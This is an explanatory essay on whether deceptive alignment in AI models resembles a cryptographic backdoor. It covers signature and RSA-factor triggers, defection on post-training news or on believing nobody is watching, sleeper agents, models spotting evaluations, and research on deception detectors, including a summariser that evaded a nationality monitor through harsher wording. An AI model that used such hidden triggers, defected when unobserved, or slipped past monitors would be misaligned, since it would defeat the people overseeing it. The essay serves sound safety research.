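The comparison with backdoors fits some possible triggers much better than others. It fits best if the model behaves well until it reads a message with a valid digital signature. Only the holder of the signing key can produce this trigger, so no one else can find it by testing. The clean model is also easy to describe as the same network without the signature check.

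A trigger that relies on a signature check is also the least likely to arise by accident, because training would have to build a check that none of its examples used. If someone finds such a check in a model, an attacker probably put it there.

*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* discusses a variant that doesn't require a secret key, which Christiano proposed as a "simple but silly example". The model waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but finding them is believed to be far beyond any existing computer, so adversarial training would never find this trigger. Evan Hubinger, who led the sleeper agent experiments, also discusses a model with this trigger in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist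 through safety training*.

The variant shows that a tester can be unable to produce a trigger even though the weights contain nothing secret. But the check still has to get into the model somehow, and gradient descent would not favor it, because no training example contains the factors. A capable model might adopt the rule deliberately, reasoning that nobody could fake this sign that its training was over. The model would then be acting as the attacker, and an auditor might find traces of its plan. An auditor who found the check itself could alter the network so that the check always succeeded, then see what the model did.

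### News from after training

Suppose instead that the model defects when it learns of events that happened after its training. This trigger distinguishes use from training quite well, and the model needs no cryptography to recognise it. Anthropic's sleeper agents responded to a crude version, a prompt that gave the year as 2024. The essay on NP-hardness says that a backdoor of this kind would look like deceptive alignment if it came from ordinary training data.

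Here, everyone eventually gets the trigger as time passes. Before then, a tester can invent news, which will fool a model that looks only for a date. A model that knows a good deal about the world may notice that the invented events don't fit together. If a model's training data end in January, a developer who waits until December can also test it on eleven months of real news. Few companies would want to hold back a product that long, but they could test last year's model, which would give some evidence about its successor if the two had similar training.

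It is less obvious what a clean model would be. A good model should also change some of its answers when it reads the news, for example after a change in tax law. The right comparison is a model that changes only the answers the news gives it good reason to change. Somebody has to judge which answers those are, and honest training doesn't automatically produce such a model.

### The belief that nobody is watching

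The case that most worries researchers has no fixed trigger. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu of ARC describes an AI that is always checking whether it could get away with murder. It finds throughout training that it could not, but one day in use it finds that it could.

The trigger is whatever leads the model to that conclusion, so a tester can produce it only by convincing the model. This may be getting harder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, asked several Google models whether the scenarios in MASK, a test of honesty, looked like instructions they would meet in real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of the scenarios unconvincing, and all but one model found most of them much less plausible than instructions written by real users. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5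 Pro often answered that an AI safety researcher had. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the direct question may itself have prompted the suspicion. A model that would call a scenario fake when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is.

So a tester may be unable to produce this trigger, just as with a signature, but here the obstacle is the model's skill at spotting tests rather than a hard mathematical problem. A better imitation of real use could overcome it. The model might also mistake a test for real use and defect. An auditor with the weights could also change the model's activations until it behaves as if it were unobserved, but that requires knowing how the model represents being observed.

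One topic in the interview with The Inside View is whether a backdoor that many different contexts can activate is a closer analogue of deceptive alignment than one with a fixed trigger. It is closer in at least this respect, because many different situations could lead a model to conclude that it was safe to defect.

The clean model is hardest to specify in this case. It might be a model that never considers whether anyone is watching, or one that does and behaves well regardless. Either would behave the same way as the deceptive model throughout training. An auditor who finds a model considering whether it is being tested hasn't found evidence of bad motives, because a well-meaning model may do the same.

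### Two senses of "easier to implant"

The argument about motives compares how hard it is to instill good motives in a model with how hard it is to confirm them. The theorems bear only on confirming them, because they show that a planted flaw can be hard to find. How easy it is to plant a flaw isn't evidence of how easy it is to instill good motives.

An efficient check that passed most well-motivated models and few badly motivated ones would also be an efficient detector of bad motives. If no such detector exists, neither does such a check. Suppose that 99% of training runs produce good motives, and that a check passes 95% of the resulting models. If the check can't distinguish good models from bad ones, it also passes about 95% of the bad ones. A model that passes is then still 99% likely to be good, as it was before the check, so the developer's confidence comes entirely from what they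 know about the training.

Instilling good motives in a model may be hard even though planting a backdoor is easy. Snoogle needs only one flaw and can put it wherever it is easiest to hide. A developer who wants a model with good motives has to avoid every serious flaw, including those nobody has thought of, which makes the developer's job more like the auditor's than like Snoogle's.

Christiano gives reasons to think that instilling good motives is hard. Developers can penalise bad behaviour, but a model may respond by trying harder to avoid the penalty without becoming better motivated. A model with an ambitious aim of its own might look especially good, because it would do whatever it took to pass evaluations and be widely used. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If instilling good motives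 is infeasible, it matters much less whether confirming them is harder.

If someone finds a procedure that reliably instils good motives, inspection may no longer be necessary. The developer could confirm a model's motives by showing that its training followed the procedure, using the same certificates and records that protect a bank from rigged random numbers. For a company that controls its own training, confirming good motives would then be little harder than instilling them. But the developer would first have to learn that the procedure was reliable. Learning this by examining the resulting models would require a way to check their motives, which is still missing. The alternative is a theory of training good enough to predict what motives a procedure will produce, but no such theory exists.

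### Examples that nobody can label

Researchers normally test a detector on cases where they know the answer. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have such cases for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

Part of the difficulty is that deceptive behaviour needn't involve any intention. A stick insect misleads birds just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Only the poker player's kind of deception could defeat ordinary testing on purpose, but all three can look alike from outside. Anthropic's sleeper agents may be closer to the dog, because they learned to respond to a trigger and it is unclear whether they were trying to make anyone believe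 anything.

Smith and colleagues discuss, as one example, a model that summarises loan applications for a second model, which makes the decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been concealing information deliberately, or it might have picked up a habit of harsher wording without being aware of why. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the task was so narrow, but say more investigation is needed to settle the question. Anyone testing a deception detector on this model therefore wouldn't know which answer to count as correct.

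Apparent lies can have other explanations too. Researchers told Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. A model trying to deceive the user would hardly have added that explanation. In another experiment, researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini maintained this so firmly under questioning that Smith and colleagues think the instructions changed what it believed about itself, which would make its answers sincere.

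Observers can often infer what people and animals believe from how they act, because they have a good idea of what they want. This is harder with a language model, because both its beliefs and its aims are in doubt, and a model that only converses takes few actions that could contradict its words.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and think none is enough alone. A model's written reasoning sometimes states an intention to deceive, which is enough to label the case as deceptive, but a detector tested only on such cases might fail on deception that the model doesn't write down. Researchers can train a false belief into a model and then train it to lie about that belief, but they must still verify that it holds the belief, which gets harder the better it lies. A detector that works on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, but nobody can test this without confirmed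 examples of strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless. Biologists have found convincing cases of strategic deception in some animals, and similar methods could work for AI systems. A researcher can change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They are also optimistic about studying models that act in complex environments, where a model's actions can contradict its statements.

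The shortage of labels weakens the argument for undetectable motives as well as the case for any particular detector. The theorems compare two specified distributions of models. Nobody can yet specify a distribution of models with good motives or a distribution of models with bad ones, so there is no precise claim about motives that a theorem could prove or refute.
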